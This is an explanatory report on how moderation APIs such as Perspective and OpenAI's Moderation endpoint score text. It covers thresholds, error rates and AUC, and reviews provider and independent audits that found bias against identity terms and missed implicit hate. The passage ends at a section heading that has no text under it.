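# Testing commercial moderation APIs: what audits of Perspective and the OpenAI Moderation endpoint have found, and the ethics of probing them

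## What moderation APIs do and how a score becomes a decision

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. A moderation API is an online service that receives text or an image from a customer's website or app and returns scores or flags for categories of harmful content, such as hate, threats or sexual material. News sites use these services to sort reader comments, and chatbot makers use them to check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The provider runs the model on its own computers, so customers and researchers can submit text and read the scores but cannot inspect the model or its training data. Most independent evidence of how often these services make mistakes therefore comes from black-box audits, in which outsiders submit texts they have already classified and compare the service's results with their own.

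### The services

Researchers have studied Perspective more than any other moderation API. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online threats, opened it to the public on 23 February 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that only four websites had been able to try it before then. It has always been free, and Jigsaw (2021) reported that it handled 500 million requests a day. Perspective works in 18 languages and has six main attributes, Jigsaw's word for categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* adds a seventh, "sexually explicit". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

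Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to rerun the studies that relied on its scores after that. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and fewer customers now want a separate, single-purpose tool.

The OpenAI Moderation endpoint (a web address to which programs send one particular kind of request) dates from 2022 and is also free. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a new model for it, omni-moderation, which accepts images as well as text. The model is based on the language model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The older text-only models stopped working on 27 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, so any audit from before September 2024 describes a model that customers can no longer call. The current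 model has kept its name since launch, and the title of OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still includes the launch date.

Omni-moderation has thirteen categories. Six work on images: two for violence, three for self-harm and one for sexual content. The other seven, which include both hate categories, both harassment categories and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model returns 0 for those seven if a customer sends a picture with no text. A hateful picture sent alone therefore gets a hate score of 0, which a careless customer could mistake for a clean result.

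Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud and the French company Mistral run comparable services. Amazon's is the toxicity detection feature of Amazon Comprehend, which supports only English, according to AWS's *Trust and safety*. A related Amazon classifier for chatbot prompts closed to new customers on 30 April 2026, but the change described in AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* does not affect toxicity detection. Microsoft is retiring its older service, Azure Content Moderator, on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested the older Microsoft service alongside Perspective and the OpenAI, Amazon and Google services. Google Cloud's product is a method called moderateText. Mistral (2026) released the second version of its moderation model in March and offers it for free.

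### From a comment to a decision

Suppose a reader of a news site submits the comment "Only an idiot would believe this article." The site's software sends the text to Perspective and lists the attributes it wants scored. It can also set what Google's *Get started with Perspective API* calls the doNotStore flag, which tells Google to delete the comment from its systems afterwards. About a tenth of a second later, Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute, say 0.87 for toxicity. Perspective can't remove the comment and doesn't decide whether it should be removed.

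Perspective scores a comment without the article, the earlier comments or information about who is speaking to whom. ModsysML's *Google*, a software maker's copy of Jigsaw's developer documentation, describes a field for such context but states that the models do not use it. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. A long comment that turns abusive only after that point could therefore get through.

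Each site decides what to do with the score. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for newsrooms, built Perspective into an older product called Talk, and its *Toxic Comments* describes the steps. The software treats a comment as harmful if it scores above a threshold, set to 0.8 by default. A reader whose comment scores 0.87 gets a warning and one chance to reword it, a limit that makes the system harder to game. If the new version scores below 0.8, it appears on the page. If it still scores above 0.8, the software hides it and puts it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. When The Coral Project introduced the feature, it said Perspective would be "a long way from being ready" if the aim were to decide without people.

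Other customers use the same score differently. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues draw on work by Rieder and Skop to describe sites where moderators use the score as a guide for each decision, and sites where people review only the comments close to the threshold. A blog with no staff may delete whatever scores above the threshold. Platforms also restrict content without deleting it, by putting it behind age barriers, blocking it in some countries, attaching a warning label or no longer recommending it.

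Jigsaw often cites The New York Times, whose moderators could once handle comments on only about a tenth of its articles. According to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, the newspaper tripled the number of articles open to comment by using a tool that sorts comments by Perspective score. The gain came from putting comments in a useful order for human moderators, which is an easier task for a classifier than making the decisions alone.

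Providers differ on how far to automate moderation. Jigsaw's research project, Conversation AI, recommends against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. Mistral offers automatic blocking as a product. In Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a customer sets a threshold for each category, and the system refuses any chatbot request that exceeds one without sending it to the language model. The customer can also choose to refuse requests when the moderation service fails. Part of the difference is probably the setting, since a reader's comment can sit in a queue for an hour, but chatbot users expect an answer too quickly for a moderator to review their requests first.

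### What the score measures

OpenAI defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. Amazon and Google Cloud also call their numbers confidence scores. A score of 0.9 rather than 0.6 therefore means that the model is more confident the text belongs in the category, not that the text is worse. A mild insult in plain words can score higher than a serious but veiled threat. In an example from Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, "The robot punched me" may get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would call the slashing more violent.

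Microsoft's newer service, Azure AI Content Safety, is an exception. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes several severity levels for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. The service's predecessor gave a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

The score also doesn't reliably measure how many people would object, though Jigsaw's wording has encouraged that reading. In a question on GitHub, a user quotes a description in which "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The claim has some basis in how Jigsaw trained the model. According to ModsysML's copy of the documentation, three to ten paid raters judged each training comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so if six of ten did, the label was 0.6.

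A model trained on such labels does learn something about disagreement, but the raters were a small paid panel, not the readers of any particular site. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that Jigsaw also adjusts the scores before customers receive them, using a collection of comments that is half toxic, unlike any real comment section. They conclude that a Perspective score does not correspond to severity, rater agreement or how common toxic comments are, which makes it safer to read the score as the model's confidence that a comment is toxic.

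In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its newer model, that the scores are "calibrated", meaning that they track the probability that a text breaks the relevant policy. If that holds exactly, about 80 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.8 break the policy. But calibration depends on the mix of texts, so scores that are right on average for OpenAI's test data may be too high on a forum where abuse is rare. OpenAI also says in the announcement that scores will be more consistent from one model to the next, but it still warns in its guide that customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them when it upgrades the model.

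### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The customer usually chooses the threshold. OpenAI returns its own yes-or-no flag for each category, and Mistral sets a default threshold at the value that worked best on an internal test set. Both also return the raw scores so that customers can set different thresholds. Google Cloud leaves the choice to the customer and says it is "not responsible for interpreting or using these scores for business decisions".

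Jigsaw's advice on thresholds, again from ModsysML's copy, starts with how many moderators a site has. A site with few might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher whose staff can read every comment might spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Jigsaw suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for researchers who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for those who filter toxic text out of training data, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers have picked thresholds study by study and often not reported them.

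An invented example shows why the choice matters. A site receives 100 comments. Its moderators read them all and agree that 20 are harmful and 80 are acceptable. The API scores the comments as follows.

| Toxicity score | Harmful comments | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | 6 | 10 |
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the software flags 12 comments, of which 10 are harmful and 2 are not. The false positive rate measures over-moderation as the share of acceptable comments that the software flags, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. The false negative rate measures under-moderation as the share of harmful comments that the software misses, here 10 of 20, or 50%.

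Now the site lowers the threshold to 0.5, with the model and its scores unchanged. The software catches six more harmful comments, so the false negative rate falls to 4 of 20, or 20%. It also flags ten more acceptable comments, so the false positive rate rises to 12 of 80, or 15%. Lowering the threshold can only add flags and raising it can only remove them, so with a given set of scores a site cannot reduce one error without risking more of the other. To reduce both, it needs a classifier that better separates harmful comments from acceptable ones.

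Which error is worse depends on who bears it. Under-moderation leaves the targets of abuse exposed, while over-moderation silences people who did nothing wrong. Hartmann and colleagues stress that both do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same social groups, a pattern that site-wide error rates can hide.

Because the rates change with the threshold, researchers also use a measure that does not depend on it, usually the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of acceptable items flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

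The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable comment. The 10 harmful comments in the top band outscore the 78 acceptable ones in the lower bands, which makes 780 pairs. The 6 in the middle band outscore the 68 at the bottom, which makes 408 more. In another 352 pairs both comments sit in the same band, and if the harmful one scores higher in half of those, that adds 176. The AUC is then (780 + 408 + 176) / 1,600, or about 0.85.

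The AUC is the same at either threshold, so it is useful for comparing services whose scores run on different scales. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to what users of the site will experience. With an AUC of 0.85, this site still misses half of its harmful comments if it leaves the threshold at 0.8.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the comments are harmful. Suppose the site receives 1,000 comments, of which still only 20 are harmful. With the same error rates at a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 16 harmful comments and 147 acceptable ones, so nine out of ten comments in the moderators' queue are acceptable. Audits often use sets in which half the texts are harmful, as Hartmann and colleagues did. The same classifier would look far more precise on such a set, with about 84% of its flags correct.

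### Toxicity and hate speech

These calculations all assume that someone has already decided which comments are harmful, and the services do not all detect the same harm. Perspective's main category is toxicity. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Hate speech is a narrower category that covers attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. "Only an idiot would believe this article" is toxic but is not hate speech, because believing an article is not a protected characteristic. OpenAI makes the same distinction. Its hate category covers groups defined by race, gender, religion and similar characteristics, so hateful content about chess players counts as harassment instead.

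Most hate speech is also toxic, and many writers treat it as a subset of toxic speech. Some hate speech falls outside that category, however, because it need not be rude. Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence from the ToxiGen test set that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur or insult, and its tone is almost scientific. This is implicit hate speech, which relies on stereotype, irony or code, so a model that has learned to look for rude wording has few cues for recognizing it.

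The definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label if either was true. Toxic comments also do not always drive people away. The same paper cites an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

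The same category name can mean different things at different providers. AWS counts speech that "criticizes" a person or group on the basis of an identity as hate speech, while OpenAI's category requires that the text express, incite or promote hate. A harsh remark about a religion's followers could meet the first definition but not the second, so the two classifiers could disagree about it and both be correct by their own providers' rules.

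Some researchers who want to measure hate speech with Perspective use its identity attack score and state that it is the nearest substitute. Hartmann and colleagues found that others report the toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that toxicity is something different. Such a study could report that hate is rising on a platform when people there are only swearing more.

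## What the providers report about their own classifiers

Jigsaw and OpenAI have both published research on how they built their classifiers and how well the classifiers perform. Both companies could inspect their training data, so their papers are good evidence of why the classifiers make particular mistakes. The papers are weaker evidence of accuracy, because each company chose its own test texts and kept the most important ones private.

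### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Soon after Perspective opened in 2017, users noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain social groups. In a set of slides, Jigsaw gives the example "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a naively trained model scored at 0.82. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team had already tested Perspective's model, which did well, and checked that the raters' labels were accurate. The problem came from the mix of comments the model was trained on.

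*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The study did not test the live API. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic, so these figures imply that nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic. For "black", the same calculation gives about one in nine, close to the average. With so few harmless uses of "gay" to learn from, the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

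An ordinary accuracy test was very unlikely to reveal this. The test set held 31,866 comments from the same source, and by the same proportions only about 70 were harmless comments containing "gay". If the model had scored all 70 above every toxic comment, the AUC would have fallen by only about 0.002. The AUC on that set was 0.960.

Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity term, a word that names a social group. Whatever the term, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless and "[term] people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. They used 51 terms to generate 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term goes into the same templates, a higher false positive rate for "gay" than for "Canadian" must come from the term.

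To weaken the link between the terms and toxicity, the team added harmless text containing the most affected terms, until texts containing each term were toxic about as often as texts in the data as a whole. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and when they checked 1,000 examples, 99.5% were. The team needed to add only 4,620 examples. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of random examples from Wikipedia articles.

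The targeted examples reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 29%, while the random ones increased them by 5%. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. This is good evidence that the skewed data caused part of the problem, but most of the disparity remained. The test also covered only terms the researchers had thought of. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) points out that the list includes terms for ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but none for social class.

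Jigsaw then opened the problem to outsiders through a contest on Kaggle, Google's website for data science competitions. It released about 2 million comments for the contest from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Research*, the labels record both toxicity and mentions of identity groups, so contestants could look for bias in real comments. Rieder and Skop describe Jigsaw's contests as a cheap source of ideas for a unit of about 50 employees, although anyone could use the open-source entries.

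### One model for many languages

Perspective originally used a separate model for each language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model to replace them. Many language models split text into words or word fragments from a fixed list, which works badly for misspellings, emoji and comments that mix languages. The new model reads bytes, the units computers use to store characters, and learns which groups of one to four bytes to combine.

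Jigsaw first trained the model to restore missing stretches of text. Half of the training text was multilingual web text, and the other half came from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that customers had sent to Perspective. Jigsaw then trained it to predict toxicity using 38 million labelled records, most of them in English.

The main test of Jigsaw's new model used 1.3 million records in 12 languages. The larger version had an average AUC of 0.919, ranging from 0.819 for Indonesian to 0.977 for English. The older Perspective model had already reached 0.974 in English, and another model that Jigsaw built for comparison reached 0.982, so the new model's benefit was mainly in other languages. When Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021, it was used only for ten added languages. English-language customers stayed on the older model at first, so the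 0.977 figure did not describe the service they received.

The same paper's results vary widely with the kind of text. On a set of veiled insults and other covert toxicity, the new model's AUC was 0.607, not far above guessing, even after extra training for that task. Lees and colleagues also tested the models on English comments in which they had replaced up to half the letters with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a". Every model did worse as the share of altered letters rose, though the new one held up best.

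The team also tested for bias with about 2 million sentences built from templates that native speakers had written. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", they compared harmless sentences containing the term with toxic sentences that did not mention it. The AUC was 0.5 or lower, so the model was no better than chance at scoring the toxic sentences higher. Jigsaw had described the same fault in English-language scoring more than four years earlier, and it reappeared in a model that the company judged ready for customers.

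Jigsaw also published a model card, a short document giving a model's test results, intended uses and training methods. In 2021, Rieder and Skop could find one only for the English toxicity model, so customers working in other languages had much less information about the models they used.

### How OpenAI built its first classifier

OpenAI's main difficulty was that harmful text was rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, a person would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts, on average, to find one hateful threat.

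OpenAI's team first defined five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had levels of severity. A call for violence against a group was the most serious form of hate, with derogatory stereotypes a level below. Neutral mentions of a group were acceptable, as were hateful statements quoted in order to comment on or condemn them.

Raters applied these categories to individual texts, and OpenAI revised their instructions after regular meetings about borderline cases. To audit the labels, staff checked 10 texts per category that raters had marked as harmful and 10 that the model rated as more likely harmful than not. They could not rely on how often auditors and raters agreed overall, because a rater who called everything harmless would nearly always be right. To find more mistakes, they split the training data in two, trained a model on each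 half and used it to score the other half. They then checked a sample of the texts where the model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, raters relabeled the whole disputed group.

To find rare cases, OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random sample of customer traffic, with personal details masked. The team then selected some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. The share of hateful texts rose from 0.17% to 3.09%. However, hateful text that the model scores near zero can reach labelers only through the random portion.

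The team filled other gaps with synthetic data. They used the language model GPT-3 to write examples of self-harm content, and for hate they used templates, as Jigsaw had. An earlier version of the classifier had marked the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, so the team wrote sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a social group or an object, such as "black blanket". They labelled the sentences about social groups hateful and those about objects harmless, so the model had to learn that neither the word "black" nor the insult alone made a sentence hateful.

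Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and average precision summarizes it across thresholds, from strict ones that catch few harmful texts to loose ones that catch nearly all. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of harmful texts in the test data, which is tiny when harm is rare. An average precision of 0.551 is therefore much better than an AUC of 0.551, since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

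The gain was uneven, and in the same experiment average precision on graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Labelled examples from real traffic helped much more than synthetic ones. When the team added 60,000 real-traffic examples, average precision on hate rose to 0.843.

Markov and colleagues report that the model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her". Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the model on text in those languages.

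### What OpenAI reports about the current model

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI says that the new model did 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test of 40 languages and improved in 98% of them. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). The new model's scores in these languages could still be low, because the multiples depend on how poorly the old model did. If OpenAI measured the gains in average precision, as it did for the chart in the announcement, the old model cannot have scored above 0.16 in Telugu, because the maximum is 1.

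OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet for developers lists average precision for each category of text, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. The sheet links to the same public test set as the earlier paper by Markov and colleagues. Since that paper, average precision has risen from 0.737 to 0.875 for violence and from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment, but has fallen slightly for hate, from 0.797 to 0.790. Unless OpenAI has changed the labels, the current model is much better at detecting violence and harassment in these texts, and no better at detecting hate.

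OpenAI discloses in the sheet that it ran the tests in September 2024 and has not included newer datasets. The sheet contains no accuracy figures for images, although six categories accept them, and no results for individual languages. On bias, OpenAI says that its models "may" still treat some groups unfairly, and cites the rise from 0.417 to 0.551 as evidence that the synthetic examples helped. Those figures come from an earlier model and measure accuracy on hateful content as a whole, which can improve while the gap between groups stays the same.

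### Why good results on a company's own test are not enough

Jigsaw trained and tested its multilingual model on texts sent to Perspective, which raters had labelled for toxicity. OpenAI likewise drew much of its training and test data from its customers' traffic. This is a reasonable way to test how a model will serve existing customers, but a high score shows mainly that the model can reproduce the raters' judgments on text similar to its training data. The model may do worse on a site with a different kind of discussion, and if the raters made a systematic mistake, repeating it raises the model's score.

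Markov and colleagues' comparison with Perspective shows that the results depend heavily on whose labels count as correct. They tested on both companies' own test sets, on TweetEval, which includes tweets labelled for hate against women and immigrants, and on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They reported the results as average precision.

| Test texts and category | Perspective | OpenAI's first classifier |
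|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set, hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| Jigsaw's test set, toxicity | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Jigsaw's test set, insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw's test set, identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Stormfront, hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |

OpenAI's classifier did better on OpenAI's labels, and Perspective did better on two of the three Jigsaw categories shown. OpenAI had no toxicity category, so it used an approximate match for that row. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because neither company labelled those texts. OpenAI's classifier did modestly better on them, but OpenAI selected the tests.

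Public test sets lose some of their value once a provider trains on them. OpenAI's training data included sentences from HateCheck, which academic researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. An OpenAI model may therefore do well on HateCheck partly because it has seen the sentences before. Markov and colleagues think training on these sentences may also be why the model marked the phrase "all immigrants" alone as hate, since 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful.

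Outsiders cannot examine the private test sets, because OpenAI withholds the one containing customer traffic for good privacy and legal reasons, and Jigsaw's is proprietary. Without access, they cannot tell whether an apparent error is the model's or the rater's, or how many of the labels ordinary readers would dispute. Such disputes may be common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Published figures may also no longer apply, since providers can update a model without telling users.

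### What critics found missing from Perspective's documentation

The most basic gap is between the public definition of toxicity, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and the raters' instructions, which required only one of the two. Rieder and Skop attributed this gap to the wording of the instructions, which also covered a comment that was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rater could label a rude joke between friends as toxic even if it would drive nobody away, or a polite comment as toxic because it might drive someone away. The model learned from these broader labels, so a customer who relies on the public definition will see flags that seem wrong but match the raters' instructions.

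Accounts of the rating process also differ. Rieder and Skop say that at least ten workers from the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower judged each comment, while ModsysML's copy of the documentation gives three to ten. The workers saw comments without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw did not document who they were, although its own study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), found that raters' identities affected how they labelled comments about identity groups. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but cannot establish whether they come from the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments.

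The undocumented 501-character limit may be partly explained by how the multilingual model was trained. Lees and colleagues set a maximum of 512 bytes when they first trained it. An English letter takes one byte, but a Korean or Japanese character usually takes three. If the 512-byte limit also applied when customers used the service, the model would have read only about 170 characters of a Korean comment.

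Jigsaw nevertheless disclosed more than its competitors. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* says that Jigsaw shared its evaluations, training data and benchmarks, but it shared only some of the training data. The main collection stayed private, while the Wikipedia and Civil Comments sets are public and researchers have used them widely. Rieder and Skop could also study Jigsaw's code, rating instructions and academic papers, and they judged that these went much further than what large platforms usually publish.

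Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective's failures "unusually well documented" and say that no comparable evidence exists for its closed competitors. They caution that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than services nobody can inspect.

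## Comparisons of several services on the same texts

Outsiders cannot check a provider's private test set, but they can send the same labelled texts to several services and compare the mistakes. This should remove the advantage that Jigsaw and OpenAI each had when they tested on their own data, but some public collections are closer to one provider's training data than to another's. Most public collections also contain far more hate than a real website does.

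### Five services and four collections of text

The largest of these comparisons is the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who sent more than five million queries to Perspective, the OpenAI Moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's moderateText and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. Researchers already knew that freely downloadable classifiers had trouble with identity terms and veiled hate. In a Weizenbaum Institute interview (*Lost in Content Moderation*, 2025), Hartmann said the team wanted to know whether companies that offer moderation at scale had fixed these problems.

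The team used four public collections of English text:

- Civil Comments: 50,000 reader comments, averaging 48 words, in which the hate is mostly explicit.
- HateXplain: 14,000 short texts with mostly explicit hate, each labelled by at least three people.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC): 33,000 texts, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it.
- ToxiGen: 7,800 sentences, partly machine-written, in which the hate is mostly implicit.

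Hartmann and colleagues describe each collection as half hateful and half acceptable, although their accuracy figures for HateXplain are consistent with about 59% of its texts being hateful. They also compared results for texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. One pass through all four collections takes about 105,000 queries per service, or 29 hours at Perspective's limit of one query a second. Most of the five million queries went to separate experiments that changed or hid single words.

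The services have different categories, so the team chose the ones that best matched each collection's labels and used the highest score among them. They appear to have counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, a lower threshold than the 0.7 or 0.9 that Jigsaw suggests to researchers.

Using the highest category score is common, but it can blur the difference between toxicity and hate. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on comments from German online newspapers, classified a text as hate speech if any of Perspective's category scores exceeded the threshold, so a swear word aimed at nobody could count as hate speech.

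Hartmann and colleagues ran the comparison in March and April 2024 and repeated it in June and July, with consistent results. Their last experiment ended on 18 August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced omni-moderation, so the OpenAI results are for its older model. Amazon and Google may also have changed their models since the audit. Once Perspective and Microsoft's service have closed, the Amazon, Google and OpenAI services will remain.

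### Which mistakes each service made

Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate (acceptable texts flagged) and then the false negative rate (hateful texts missed).

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Cloud | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
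| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI (older model) | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | unclear |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

All five services missed much more implicit hate than explicit hate. The difference was largest for Perspective, which missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments but 75.4% of those in ToxiGen. It wrongly flagged almost nothing in ToxiGen, so it classified most of that collection, hateful or not, as harmless.

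On HateXplain, the main problem was over-moderation. Every service flagged more than 40% of the acceptable texts. The words that contributed most to these errors included swear words, slurs and the names of social groups. A service that performs well on long reader comments can therefore fail on short posts in rougher language, even when the hate in both is explicit.

The OpenAI figures for ToxiGen are unclear, apparently because of a printing error. The 2025 audit reports a false positive rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 33.2%, which would make OpenAI the best of the five services at catching implicit hate. On balanced data, those rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit by the same group (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer), gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match the reported accuracy either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0%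 would match, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point, and the older OpenAI model probably missed more than half of the hateful sentences.

The earlier audit covered the same services except Perspective. It included another collection, MegaSpeech, whose creators used generative AI to add variety. OpenAI had the best overall result on MegaSpeech, wrongly flagging 8.4% of acceptable texts and missing 37.3% of hateful ones. Google's service flagged 41.3% of the acceptable texts, so it tended to over-moderate in all five collections.

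Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, though half of the 400 are acceptable. For some groups, its false positive rate reached 99%. Hartmann and colleagues wrote in the four-service audit that they could not entirely rule out a mistake of their own, but the over-flagging persisted when they changed which of Google's categories they counted.

The choice of categories is still a plausible cause. Several of Google's categories, such as health, politics, and religion and belief, are topics rather than harms, and the appendix to the 2025 audit lists them among its category configurations. If they counted towards the highest score, a friendly sentence about a synagogue would be flagged for its subject. This would fit the three collections with results by group, in all of which Google's service did worst on texts about Jewish and Muslim people and, where there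 were enough texts to test, disabled people. Anyone repeating the audit could check this by first rerunning the Google test with only the categories for insults, toxicity and derogatory speech.

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used a version of the AUC that Dixon and colleagues had introduced. They mixed texts about one group with an equal number of texts drawn from the whole collection, then measured how well each service ranked hateful texts above acceptable ones. On Civil Comments, either Amazon or Perspective did best for each of the eight groups. On ToxiGen, OpenAI did best for six of the eight.

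Scores on ToxiGen texts about LGBTQIA+ people ranged from 0.86 for OpenAI to 0.49 for Microsoft, which is no better than guessing. Some groups had few texts. Civil Comments, for example, had only 130 about Latinx people, so small differences between services for that group may be due to chance.

### Why Perspective did well on Civil Comments

Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, 0.829 on ToxiGen, 0.739 on SBIC and 0.702 on HateXplain. The Civil Comments figure is within the 0.97 to 0.99 range that Jigsaw reports in its documentation, but the other three are far below that range.

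Jigsaw published Civil Comments with toxicity labels. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out that toxicity test sets usually take their labels from the same rating scheme that Jigsaw used for Perspective's training data. A high score on such a set therefore shows little more than that Perspective has learned the scheme. The other three collections came from academic researchers looking for hate and stereotypes, and two of them focus on wording that is not openly rude.

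Amazon did even better on Civil Comments, with an AUC of 0.974 and an accuracy of 92.2%. In the four-service audit, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its classifier on this public dataset, but their only evidence is the high score. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amazon's accuracy was between 70% and 80% on the other three collections, but the comments may simply be easier to classify. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the team kept only texts on which all raters agreed.

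### Good rankings with poor accuracy

On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.829 but an accuracy of only 61.6%, when guessing would give 50%. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gives most hateful sentences about 0.3 and most acceptable ones about 0.1. Its AUC is close to 1 because it ranks nearly every pair correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing.

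The threshold probably caused some of Perspective's errors on ToxiGen. Perspective usually scored hateful sentences higher than acceptable ones, but three quarters of the hateful ones scored below the threshold. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold would have raised accuracy to about 75%. Across the audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC tended to be higher than accuracy, and they concluded that the thresholds may have caused some of the mistakes.

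A customer can't easily benefit from this. A threshold low enough to catch ToxiGen's implicit hate would also flag more harmless comments that contain a mild insult, and the customer doesn't know which kind of comment will arrive next. To find a suitable threshold, it would have to label a sample of its own comments.

### What happens when toxic comments are rare

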